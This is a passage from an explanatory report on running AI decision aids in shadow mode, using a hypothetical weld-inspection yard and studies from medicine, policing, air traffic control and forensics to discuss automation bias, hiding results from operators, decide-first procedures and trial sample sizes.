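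The workshops concerned systems whose output would count in decisions, and the workshop findings are not formal regulatory positions. But a shadow run is often a trial for that kind of use, and a yard might be tempted to try out the paperwork too. If it asked inspectors to explain each disagreement with the adviser, they would have to write about 101 accepted welds a month, while 1,843 would need no explanation. Busy inspectors would soon learn that agreeing with the adviser was less work. The rule would also give them a reason to look at the adviser's results before signing, and some would then start to follow them.

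### The moral crumple zone

Operators may be right to expect more than their share of blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives that name to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

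One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of one critical water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, but had kept the reactor running.

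Early news coverage blamed human error. A presidential commission identified systemic problems, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that attention focused on them and not on the people who had designed the control room, managed the plant and regulated it. Elish is interpreting selected accidents and their coverage, and does not measure how often blame is misplaced.

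The concept only partly fits shadow mode. Inspectors at the yard make the decision themselves and the adviser controls nothing, so they are not answering for a machine's actions. They could still end up in a similar position if the yard blamed them for departing from advice it had deliberately hidden, or for skimming films when managers had set the workload and praised the adviser. In Elish's cases blame moves from the system to the nearest person, but an inspector who justifies a decision afterwards by writing "AI adviser also clear" is trying to move some of it back to the system.

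### Facial-recognition "leads" in American policing

Police use of facial recognition suggests that a written rule may not stop people from using an output as a justification. The software compares a face in an image, often from a surveillance camera, with stored photographs and returns possible matches. The ACLU of Minnesota quotes the Detroit police policy of September 2019, which calls a result an investigative lead and states in capital letters that officers must not treat it as a positive identification. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a match "a strong clue, and nothing more". Clare Garvie, a lawyer who studied the practice, told Grid that most if not all of the policies she had read contained this restriction, but that she knew of about half a dozen cases in which police had used a match as probable cause for an arrest.

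In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that agencies across the United States were using facial recognition software as a shortcut to arrest people without other evidence. According to Biometric Update, the Post's reporters identified 75 departments that used the software, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin after a detective built a case on a match the software suggested, and he needed more than two years to clear his name.

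Similar cases were still coming to light in late 2026. McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) describes police in Florida treating possible matches as probable cause. In November, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit against a detective who allegedly relied on a match alone, although his department's policy allowed matches only as leads. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based solely on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen recent wrongful arrests linked to the technology. That count includes only cases that surfaced, so it doesn't show how often police break the rule that matches are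 only leads.

A shadow-mode result has even less standing than a police lead, because officers may investigate a person after a match, but nobody may act on a shadow result. The match also came before the arrest and helped cause it, whereas in post-hoc justification the decision comes first.

The police files also give the opposite false impression, because the officers used a result and left it out, whereas the yard's inspector puts a result into the file without having used it. Biometric Update notes that officers often used wording that obscured the software's role, such as an arrest made "by utilization of investigative databases". The Daily Record (2026), covering a case in Maryland, quotes an expert on officers who seek charges without revealing that facial recognition produced the lead. The police cases are therefore weak evidence that operators will cite a shadow result, but better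 evidence that a written restriction is not enough to control how people use an output and that the paperwork may not show what they did.

### What the adviser's agreement is worth

The yard's inspectors accept 1,944 welds a month, of which 4 (0.21%) have an actionable defect. The adviser clears about 95% of the accepted welds, so an inspector who wants support for an acceptance will nearly always find it. Even if an inspector accepted all 2,000 films without looking at one, the adviser would agree on 1,866 of them, or 93%, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the inspector did the job properly.

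The adviser's agreement may still be good evidence about the weld. Its strength depends on what share of the accepted defective welds the adviser also clears, and what share of the accepted sound ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the factor by which agreement changes the odds of a defect. Before anyone consults the adviser, those odds are 4 to 1,940. If the adviser's errors are independent of the inspectors', it clears 10% of the defective welds and 95% of the sound ones, so its agreement cuts the odds to roughly a ninth of what they were. The table compares this with cases in which the adviser tends to miss the same defects as the inspectors.

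| What is known about an accepted weld | Welds in this group | Defective welds among them | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector accepted it | 1,944 | 4 | 0.21% |
| The adviser agrees, and its errors are independent | 1,843 | 0.4 on average | 0.02% |
| The adviser agrees, but misses three of the same four defects | 1,846 | 3 | 0.16% |
| The adviser agrees, but misses all four | 1,847 | 4 | 0.22% |

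In the last row, agreement is no evidence that a weld is sound. The chance of a defect is very slightly higher after agreement, because the adviser has flagged some of the sound welds and none of the defective ones.

The yard's monthly totals can't show which of these cases applies, but some overlap seems likely. A faint defect on a poor film is hard for any reader to spot, and if human inspectors labelled the adviser's training images, it may have learned to miss some of the same defects they do.

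On their own, the inspectors' rejections are right 64% of the time. If the adviser's errors are independent of theirs, it flags about 32 of the 36 defective welds they reject but only one of the 20 sound ones, so about 97% of the rejections it supports are right. In a dispute with a fabricator over the cost of a repair, the adviser's agreement would give an inspector a strong argument that the weld was bad.

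The argument would be about the weld, however, and the inspector's entry is also meant to record why the inspector made the decision. If the real reason was a dark line on the film, a second inspector can check it. If the line turns out to be a scratch, the yard learns something about how its inspectors read scratches. The yard learns nothing if the entry gives the adviser's opinion instead, and an inspector who had no good reason can hide that by citing the adviser.

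An entry about an acceptance can also make a weld look better protected than it was. A reader would think the yard had relied on two readings before releasing the weld, when it had relied on only one. If inspectors cited every agreement with the adviser and no disagreements, the files would include 1,843 agreements a month but none of the 101 flags in the log.

Citing the result also assumes that the adviser is reliable, which the trial is meant to test. Until the yard has compared both sets of readings with the reference results, it doesn't know whether the adviser's clearance cuts the chance of a defect to 0.02% or leaves it at 0.16%. If managers later count entries that cite the clearance as decisions the adviser helped to get right, the yard may adopt the adviser partly because of sentences that inspectors added after making their decisions.

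## Choosing who may see the adviser's results, and when

Controlling who sees the adviser's results is the most direct safeguard a trial manager has, because inspectors can't follow a result they have never seen or quote it in a file. The manager needs to decide who will see the results, and when, before the first film arrives, because the yard can release withheld results later, but inspectors who have watched the adviser at work can't unlearn their opinion of it.

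### Four levels of exposure

At the lowest level of exposure, the yard hides every result from all operational staff, including supervisors, until the stage is over. Only the trial team opens the log. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes such a stage at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Over six months in 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. Hiding them mattered because clinicians influence when patients go home. A doctor who read "five days" on admission might have planned a discharge for the fifth day, and the prediction would then have come true partly because the doctor had seen it.

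While the results are hidden, the trial team can measure detection, false alarms and how often the adviser returns no answer. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists further uses, such as choosing the thresholds between risk categories and testing whether the system fits the existing workflow. Individual results cannot sway operators, but operators may still become complacent. This level suits any adviser that has not yet worked on the site's own live cases, though the team learns nothing about how inspectors would use the results.

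With delayed release, operators see the results for a batch of cases after the organisation has closed them. This still counts as a silent trial under the definition in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which requires only that clinical teams do not get the results "at the time of treatment". Delayed release also lets inspectors help explain the adviser's mistakes. An engineer sees only that the adviser flagged 98 sound welds, but an inspector may recognise the same processing scratch on most of the films.

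The delay protects the cases in the batch but not later ones, because inspectors who have gone through a month of results will form a view of how good the adviser is. The delay also has to last longer than any period in which staff can still add to the file. In the earlier example, the fabricator disputed the repair after two weeks, so a one-week delay would have let the inspector cite the flag. Delayed release is most useful when the trial team has found errors it can't explain, and it is best done after the team has collected enough cases for its main measurements.

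Operators can also see each result as soon as they have recorded their own judgement, under the decide-first rule. The team then learns which disagreements make inspectors change their minds and whether they are right to, and it still has an independent first reading of every film. But seeing the result for one film can affect how an inspector reads the next. The adviser agrees with about 95% of the inspectors' acceptances, so an inspector would soon see a long run of reassuring results. This level suits an organisation that has finished its hidden stage and wants to study how people respond to the adviser.

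Showing results during the work gives staff the greatest exposure to them. Staff can then say whether the display is clear, and the team can time how long they take to read it. However, the yard can no longer measure the inspectors' accuracy separately from the adviser's, and every kind of influence described so far becomes possible. Live display is best kept for a short rehearsal before the organisation moves beyond shadow mode. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a similar order for a model that would help doctors choose heart drugs. Researchers would first evaluate a locked model, one that nobody alters during the test, without showing clinicians its predictions. Later studies would show clinicians the predictions and examine usability, automation bias and how often clinicians overrule the model.

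Researchers can study how people use a system without showing it to the operators whose decisions count, by having other people shadow the live work. The SESAR Joint Undertaking describes a three-week air traffic control trial in which twelve Swedish controllers in Malmö used a remote-tower display to shadow all the live traffic at Ängelholm airport, 100 kilometres away. They tried it in daylight, darkness and low visibility, and said the image was "now pretty impressive". A weld yard could do something similar by sending copies of its films, with the adviser's results, to inspectors at another site. Their readings would show whether people understand the display, but probably not how they behave when a wrong call has consequences.

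Measuring the system and its usability in a single run is riskier. *Results from SESAR Exercise at Hamburg Airport* reports a shadow-mode exercise for conventional software that alerts tower controllers when they give a clearance that contradicts an earlier one. The exercise assessed both usability and whether the software detected all the defined conflicts. If seeing such alerts makes controllers more careful about their clearances, the software will have fewer conflicts to detect.

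### What clinical silent trials have found

Medicine has the best-documented hidden stages. *The silent trial* describes a 2020 trial in which clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital treated infants with swollen kidneys as usual while a separate research team ran a model for predicting kidney obstruction on the infants' ultrasound images and recorded its predictions. The main measure was AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. AUC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

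The model had scored 0.90 on stored images but 0.50 on the first 523 kidneys in the silent trial. It classed every kidney as obstructed, so it was useless despite its 100% detection rate. A trial report that gave only the detection rate would not have shown this failure.

The team first suspected that differences in the patients were the cause, since the new ones were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model with the new cases, so they could no longer use those cases as a test. They ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys, where the AUC was 0.91. The final model found 97% of the obstructed kidneys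 but cleared only 54% of the others, so about four in five of its warnings would still have been false.

No clinician saw the faulty predictions, so the faults could not influence treatment decisions. If staff had seen them, they would have received a warning about every infant, and many would probably have stopped trusting the system before the team repaired it.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* shows how a hidden stage can help configure a system. The software can report 124 kinds of finding, and seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester had to choose which ones should move an X-ray up the radiologist's queue. They ran it in shadow mode on 13,802 X-rays over two months in 2024, and also on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer. One set of 18 findings would have prioritised 11% of the referrals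 and caught 91% of the known cancers. A set of 41 would have caught 97% but prioritised 38% of the referrals. Clinicians chose a set of 32, which caught 96% and prioritised 22%.

The Greater Manchester team could compare workloads this way because the software was running on ordinary referrals. Two months was too short to learn which of those patients had cancer, so the team assumed that 1% did. Varying that assumption from 0.5% to 2% changed the estimated false-alarm rate by only about one percentage point.

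Neither trial could show how clinicians would react to the results, and the wider literature has a similar gap. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Tikhomirov's team, covers 75 silent evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. It found that they overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the system's outputs against what was clinically true on site, and they included relatively little about how people and the system would interact. Some of this gap is unavoidable when the results are hidden, but the Toronto team still timed its application (under a minute per prediction), designed the display with staff, and surveyed patients' families about their attitudes to AI.

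### How hidden results leak

Inspectors can learn the adviser's results even when their screens don't show them. In Toronto, the people who ran the model did not treat the patients, which removed the most obvious way for results to reach those who did. Results can reach inspectors in other ways in a weld yard, and the table lists those that the trial team should expect in an ordinary working week. The list is based on reasoning about how such a yard operates, not on a count of recorded cases.

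| Route | How inspectors could learn a result | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Shared screens | The adviser runs on a workstation that inspectors use, or adds its marks to the stored film image | Store results where inspectors' accounts can't open them, and keep the film image free of marks |
| Order of work | The software moves suspicious films to the front of the queue | Keep films in their usual order |
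| Maintenance staff | An engineer opens recent results to diagnose a fault and mentions one | Give engineers error codes and test films instead of live results |
| Shift handover | Someone who has heard about a flag passes it on with the unfinished work | Limit the handover form to the routine process, and have staff report any leak to the trial team, not to colleagues |
| Supervisors | Monthly totals show which inspector or fabricator has the most flags | Release no totals until the stage ends |
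| Follow-up requests | The trial team asks for a film again, and the inspector guesses that the adviser flagged it | Request unflagged films just as often |

Some leaks will happen anyway. For each one, the trial team should record the case, who learned the result and when, so that it can analyse those cases separately. An inspector who reports overhearing a result is helping the trial, and reprimanding them will discourage people from reporting further leaks.

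These barriers hide individual results but not the trial itself. Some researchers conceal that too. Under the trial protocol in *AI-driven early detection of severe influenza in Jiangsu, China*, clinicians in the control group are not to know that the AI model exists. Hiding the adviser's existence would remove one cause of complacency from a hidden stage, but it would be hard to do in a yard where engineers have to connect the adviser to the film scanner. Inspectors who found out might never trust the trial team again. A yard would probably do better to tell inspectors about the trial and assure them that nobody is using the adviser to catch their mistakes.

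### When a hidden result points to serious danger

The yard's promise not to act on the adviser's results becomes awkward if the adviser flags a weld that an inspector has just accepted and whose failure could injure someone. The log may then contain evidence of a dangerous defect.

One can argue for not acting on the adviser's flags. The adviser is unproven, the routine process gives the same protection as before the trial, and about 97 of the 101 accepted welds that the adviser flags each month are sound. Acting on the flags would also mean that the adviser was no longer in shadow mode. The counterargument is that, after an accident, an organisation will struggle to defend collecting warnings of serious harm and arranging for nobody to read them.

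The two clinical trials offer little guidance, since neither published account includes a rule for disclosing a dangerous result. The Greater Manchester study had an estimated 2,855 false alarms under the chosen settings, and the team acknowledges that some of those X-rays may show cancers that nobody had diagnosed at the time. The team also anonymised the data before analysis, so an analyst who noticed a worrying case presumably could not have identified the patient.

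A workable compromise is to have a person check the flag and to disclose only what that person finds. Suppose the yard classes one weld in ten as critical before the trial, meaning its failure could cause serious harm. About ten of the 101 flags on accepted welds will then concern critical welds. Each day, the trial software sends the films of those welds to a qualified reviewer who works outside the yard's inspection team and has no stake in the adviser's success. It mixes in an equal number of films of accepted welds that the adviser did not flag, and does not tell the reviewer which are which. The reviewer therefore reads about 20 films a month, all before the welds leave the yard.

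If the reviewer finds an actionable defect, he or she tells the shift supervisor that a second reading has raised a concern, and the yard follows its normal procedure for a suspect weld. Nobody mentions the adviser. If the adviser's errors are independent of the inspectors' and the reviewer also detects 90% of defects, this procedure would stop a dangerous weld about once every three months. A reviewer with the inspectors' false-rejection rate would also stop a sound weld about once every five months.

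A daily check is enough for welds because they are still in the yard the next day. Some hospital findings need action within minutes, so the organisation must either have someone reviewing the adviser's results around the clock or state openly that only the routine process protects patients during the trial.

The trial team should mark each disclosed case but keep it in the comparison. It should record the inspector's acceptance as the routine decision, with its original time, and the reviewer's finding as a separate entry. Dropping disclosed cases would overstate the share of defects that inspectors find. If the yard reviewed every flag and dropped three confirmed defects a month, the inspectors would appear to find 36 of 37 defects, or 97%, when they had found 36 of 40, or 90%.

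The yard also needs to record the weld's condition before any repair. Otherwise a repaired weld will look like one that was flagged but never failed, and someone may later count the flag as a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes a related problem in hospitals. Kim and colleagues showed that a successful model can appear to get worse because staff act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicted.

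This rule lets the adviser affect a few decisions, and the trial plan should state this. It may also make inspectors less careful. The manager can reduce that risk by telling them that the review leaves out nine welds in ten and every defect the adviser misses.

### Why inspectors' own calls can't be the reference result

Treating the inspectors' decisions as the truth would be the easiest way to score the adviser, but it would count the inspectors' mistakes against the adviser. At the weld yard, inspectors reject 56 welds a month, of which 20 are sound. If the adviser's errors are independent of theirs, it flags about 33 of the 56, so its detection rate would appear to be 60% when it is 90%. A perfect adviser would flag only the 36 with real defects and score 64%. To score 100%, the adviser would have to reject all 56, including the 20 sound welds. The four defects that inspectors miss would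 count as sound welds, so the yard would record a false alarm each time the adviser found one.

If inspectors can see the adviser's results, the comparison also becomes circular. When an inspector rejects a sound weld because the adviser flagged it, the comparison counts the adviser's false alarm as a confirmed detection.

Clinical trials often can't avoid some dependence on human decisions. The Toronto team counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons eventually operated on it, and acknowledged that the decision to operate depends on patients' preferences, surgeons' judgement and changing guidelines. Hiding the predictions at least ensured that the model had not influenced the surgeons. The Greater Manchester team included a past cancer only if the original radiology report had noted an abnormality. That was reasonable for a system meant to reorder the queue for radiologists, but the 96% detection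 rate does not cover cancers that radiologists overlooked.

A better reference result comes from people or tests that are independent of both the operator and the adviser. In the Jiangsu influenza protocol, adjudicators decide whether each case was severe without knowing the model's output or the patient's group. At the weld yard, a panel of senior readers could do the same, or the yard could test the welds by another method such as ultrasound. A panel reading the same films may make the same mistakes as the inspectors, so a second method is better where the yard can afford it.

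The yard also has to check films that neither the inspector nor the adviser flagged. If the panel reads only flagged films, it will never discover a defect that the adviser missed, and the adviser's detection rate will look perfect. About 1,843 films a month get a clean result from both. If the inspector and the adviser err independently, only about two of these films in five months will contain a defect, so a panel that randomly sampled 100 a month would take about four years, on average, to find one. A trial that depends on the detection rate therefore needs reference results for nearly all its films, or a supply of films with known defects.

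Some work has no single correct answer. Aerospace America describes plans for "shadow mode live trials" by Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. An AI agent would direct digital copies of real aircraft, and researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty at Swanwick in southern England. Once the agent routes one aircraft differently, its traffic no longer matches the controllers' traffic, so its later instructions can't be marked right or wrong against theirs. It is fairer to compare results, such as whether each kept the aircraft safely apart.

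### How long the hidden stage must last

The hidden stage has to continue until the trial team has enough reference results to answer its main question. With the yard's 1,960 sound welds from a single month, the team could estimate a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about one percentage point. Defects are much rarer, so estimating the detection rate takes longer and determines how long the stage lasts.

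Suppose the yard wants to show 90% detection with 95% confidence, the standard that the developers of the nuclear weld system hope to meet. It needs a test that an adviser with a true detection rate of 90% or less would pass no more than 5% of the time. An adviser that detects exactly 90% of defects has a 0.9 to the power *n* chance of finding *n* in a row, which is 5.2% for 28 defects and 4.7% for 29. The smallest test that meets the standard therefore uses 29 defects and allows no misses. A test that allows one miss needs 46 defects, and one that allows two needs 61.

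Such a test is very hard to pass for an adviser that only just meets the standard. The table shows the chance of passing for advisers with different true detection rates.

| Test | True rate 90% | True rate 95% | True rate 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 defects, no miss | 5% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 defects, at most one miss | 5% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 defects, at most two misses | 5% | 41% | 88% |

The yard's own adviser finds 90% of defects, so it would almost certainly fail, and a longer trial designed to the same standard would not help. An adviser has to be clearly better than 90% to have a good chance of proving that it finds at least 90% of defects. Even one that finds 95% needs a test of about 180 defects, allowing up to 11 misses, for a four-in-five chance of passing. At 40 defects a month, the shortest test would take the yard about three weeks and the 180-defect test four and a half months.

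The trial team has to choose one test in advance. If it starts with the 29-defect test, then extends it to 46 defects after one miss and to 61 after a second, an adviser with a true detection rate of 90% gets three chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to 9%.

These figures also assume that the defects are independent and typical of the yard's work. Ten pores from one badly adjusted welding machine are closer to one test of the adviser than to ten. To prove 90% detection for a particular type of defect, the yard has to count that type separately. If the type appears five times a month, the yard would need about six months to collect 29 examples and three years to collect 180.

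A large number of cases doesn't guarantee variety either. In 2019 NATS began non-operational trials at Heathrow of a camera system that shows controllers when an arriving aircraft has left the runway. It planned to study more than 50,000 arrivals. Avionics International (2020) reported that NATS had analysed more than 40,000 and was pleased with the results, but still had to examine how the system performed in fog. A yard that runs its hidden stage on one film scanner, or through one fabricator's busy season, could have a similar gap in its cases.

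Changing the adviser restarts the count, as it did in Toronto, because earlier results come from a system that no longer exists. The yard should also allow time for reference results to arrive. If the panel reports six weeks after the films, the adviser's results must stay hidden for those six weeks too, unless the team has already stopped collecting cases.

A site with only two defects a month would wait more than a year for 29 defects and seven and a half years for 180, and few managers could keep results secret for that long. The site can make up the shortfall with seeded cases, which are films with known defects placed among the real ones. These measure detection only of the kinds of defect that somebody thought to include, so the site would still need its ordinary films to find out how the adviser handles everything else.

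## Making operators decide before they see the result

The decide-first rule suits a yard that has finished its hidden stage. Under this rule, an inspector records a final judgement on each film before seeing the adviser's result, and anyone who opens the file later can see that judgement.

### The procedure for one case

1. **Examine.** The inspector reads the film with the drawing and the acceptance limits to hand. The display shows nothing from the adviser.
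2. **Record.** The inspector enters "accept" or "reject", the reasons, and a confidence level from 50% (a guess) to 100%. The reasons give the position of every feature the inspector considered, including any that looked harmless.
3. **Lock.** The inspector signs, and from then on nobody can alter the entry.
4. **Reveal.** The adviser's result appears beside the locked entry.
5. **Keep or revise.** The inspector either confirms the decision or opens a revision, which is a separate, marked entry below the original with its own author and reasons.

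Locking in a confidence level with each decision keeps operators from later misstating how sure they were. An inspector who accepted a weld and recorded 95% confidence can't claim a month later to have been unsure about it.

Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a similar sequence in which accountants record their own estimate before they see an AI system's output and sources. They have not tested whether this improves accountants' judgement, and they warn that compulsory checks can become a formality. That could easily happen at the weld yard. Only one film in 50 shows an actionable defect, so an inspector who signs "accept, nothing seen" without looking will be right 98% of the time.

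The yard can make it harder to fill in an entry without examining the radiograph by asking for one detail that a person can supply only by looking, such as the thinnest wire visible on the image-quality gauge. It can also remove the incentive to rush by releasing the AI's results at a fixed time at the end of the shift, so that signing early doesn't bring them any sooner. Releasing them together also prevents the result for one film from influencing how the inspector reads the next one that day.

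If recording reasons takes an extra 20 seconds a film, the yard's 2,000 films would need about 11 more hours of inspectors' time a month. A yard that can't spare that time could apply the rule to a random fifth of the films and keep the results for the rest hidden.

### Early experiments on deciding first

Deciding first is one kind of cognitive forcing function, an interruption that makes people think a case through when they might otherwise take the easy answer. Medicine already used others, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, when *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on AI advice. The study asked 199 people recruited online to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrate from pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

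Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient on the questions the AI got wrong.

| How people worked | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
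|---|---|
| Without AI | 49% |
| With a forcing function | 27% |
| With the suggestion shown immediately | 8% |

Forcing functions therefore prevented a little under half of the damage that wrong advice did. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, people with forcing functions did no better than people who saw the suggestion immediately.

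Buçinca and colleagues found that participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and least liked and trusted the designs that best protected them from the AI's mistakes. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among them, the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. The rise from 3% to 6% among other participants could have been due to chance.

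The rule's unpopularity matters less in a shadow trial, where inspectors have to make the decision anyway, than in a product people are free to ignore, where it would be a serious drawback. But the trial team shouldn't assume that low ratings under this rule reflect the quality of the adviser. The people affected by the decisions may welcome the rule. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, a pair of experiments with written medical scenarios, reports that participants volunteered a preference for doctors who form their own view before getting AI support.

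Reading dog X-rays is much closer to reading weld films. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, the eleven reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the eight.

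On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, deciding first made the radiologists slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few people, these differences are only suggestive. Deciding first did not take significantly longer (a median of 152 seconds per image against 139).

After making their own decisions, the radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5% of those on which they had first disagreed with the AI. They also rated the AI as less useful than the other group did. If inspectors behave the same way, the decide-first rule will protect the routine process well, but the yard will learn little about what the adviser could contribute.

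### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later findings differ on what people do after they see the AI's answer. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 70 American physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. That gap was not statistically significant, but the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Physicians using conventional resources scored 75%.

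Deciding first can therefore reduce accuracy somewhat when the AI is good and people are free to use it. Operators in a shadow trial go without the AI's help anyway, so this loss is a stronger argument against keeping the rule after adoption than against using it during the trial.

In the same trial, physicians who answered first took 688 seconds a case, against 631 for the others, but the difference was not significant. When Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. All six were among the 43 asked to answer first. These lapses happened even though a facilitator ran every session, so a yard should expect at least as many on an ordinary shift.

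The operator's answer can also influence the AI. These physicians pasted their own answers into the AI system along with the case, and in the transcripts its supposedly independent analysis appeared to draw on those answers. An adviser in shadow mode therefore has to produce and store its result without access to the operator's entry. This is easy to arrange for software that reads only films, but a chatbot that can open the whole case file has to be firmly blocked from reading the entry.

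Fogliato's radiologists stuck to their first answers, but *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's evidence converged strongly on its conclusions. Physicians who worked alongside the AI from the start stayed more independent and gained about as much accuracy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

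People may cling to their first answer or abandon it, and a manager can't predict from these studies which will happen at a particular site. Neither changes the locked first entry, so the trial team should always score the inspector on that entry.

### Showing evidence in place of a recommendation

In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke object that people who decide first become anchored to their own prediction and then have to reason backwards to make sense of the AI's answer. One alternative they discuss is an AI that gives evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending any.

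Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared the two approaches. They showed 290 British adults sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a given theme. One group had no AI. Three groups received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone or with more information. The last group could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but got no recommendation.

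Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)], where *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower *c* means the person says "yes" more readily. Compared with no AI, recommendations alone lowered *c* by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. The fall of 0.09 in the evidence-only group could have been chance. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no steadier.

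If a shift of 0.19 made the yard's inspectors readier to see defects but left their skill unchanged, they would find about 37 defects a month instead of 36 and wrongly reject about 33 sound welds instead of 20. Nobody has tested whether the shift found with a word puzzle also occurs with weld films, where most of the adviser's results would be clearances and might make inspectors less ready to see defects.

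The evidence-only group was also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds a puzzle compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation. Some professionals may accept the delay. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports that clinicians in simulated consultations about diabetes and childbirth generally preferred a tool that gave them relevant facts and risk figures without a recommendation. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians who reject a recommendation will have to justify doing so if the patient comes to harm. Without a recommendation, they have less to justify, and probably less to cite in support of a decision they had already made.

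Even with an evidence-only display, the yard still needs to hide results during shadow mode, because a circle drawn on a film shows the inspector the adviser's verdict almost as clearly as the word "flagged". After the entry is locked, the yard could improve the reveal by showing the position and size of whatever the adviser detected, without its verdict. An inspector can check a position on a film in seconds, and *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone.

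### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic laboratories had a version of the decide-first rule before most AI researchers were interested in it. A fingerprint examiner compares an often smudged mark from a crime scene with a clean print from a suspect. An examiner who studies the suspect's print first may then see features in the smudge that aren't there. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to the Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. According to *Biased and Biasing*, an official review found that circular reasoning had contributed to the mistake. Partly in response, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach, in which examiners analyze the crime-scene mark before they see the suspect's print.

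In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) named their method linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the trace alone and documents its features before seeing anything from the suspect. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* also describes a limit on what the examiner may change after seeing the suspect's material, which many decide-first designs lack. The examiner also has to document every change.

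An expanded version covers everything else an examiner learns about a case. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should see only what is relevant to their task, starting with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the questioned document before seeing any of the suspect's writing. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) has a worksheet laboratories can use to plan this order. Similarly, a weld inspector would read the film first and see the adviser's result last. The fabricator's name could also wait until after the first reading, since inspectors may have opinions about particular firms.

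The evidence that extra information sways experts is stronger than the evidence that withholding it reduces mistakes. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found 29 studies, in 14 forensic disciplines, demonstrating confirmation bias. It also describes fingerprint examiners who tended to withdraw their own earlier matches when researchers gave them context suggesting the prints didn't match. Such studies make withholding information sensible, but they don't measure whether laboratories that do so make fewer mistakes.

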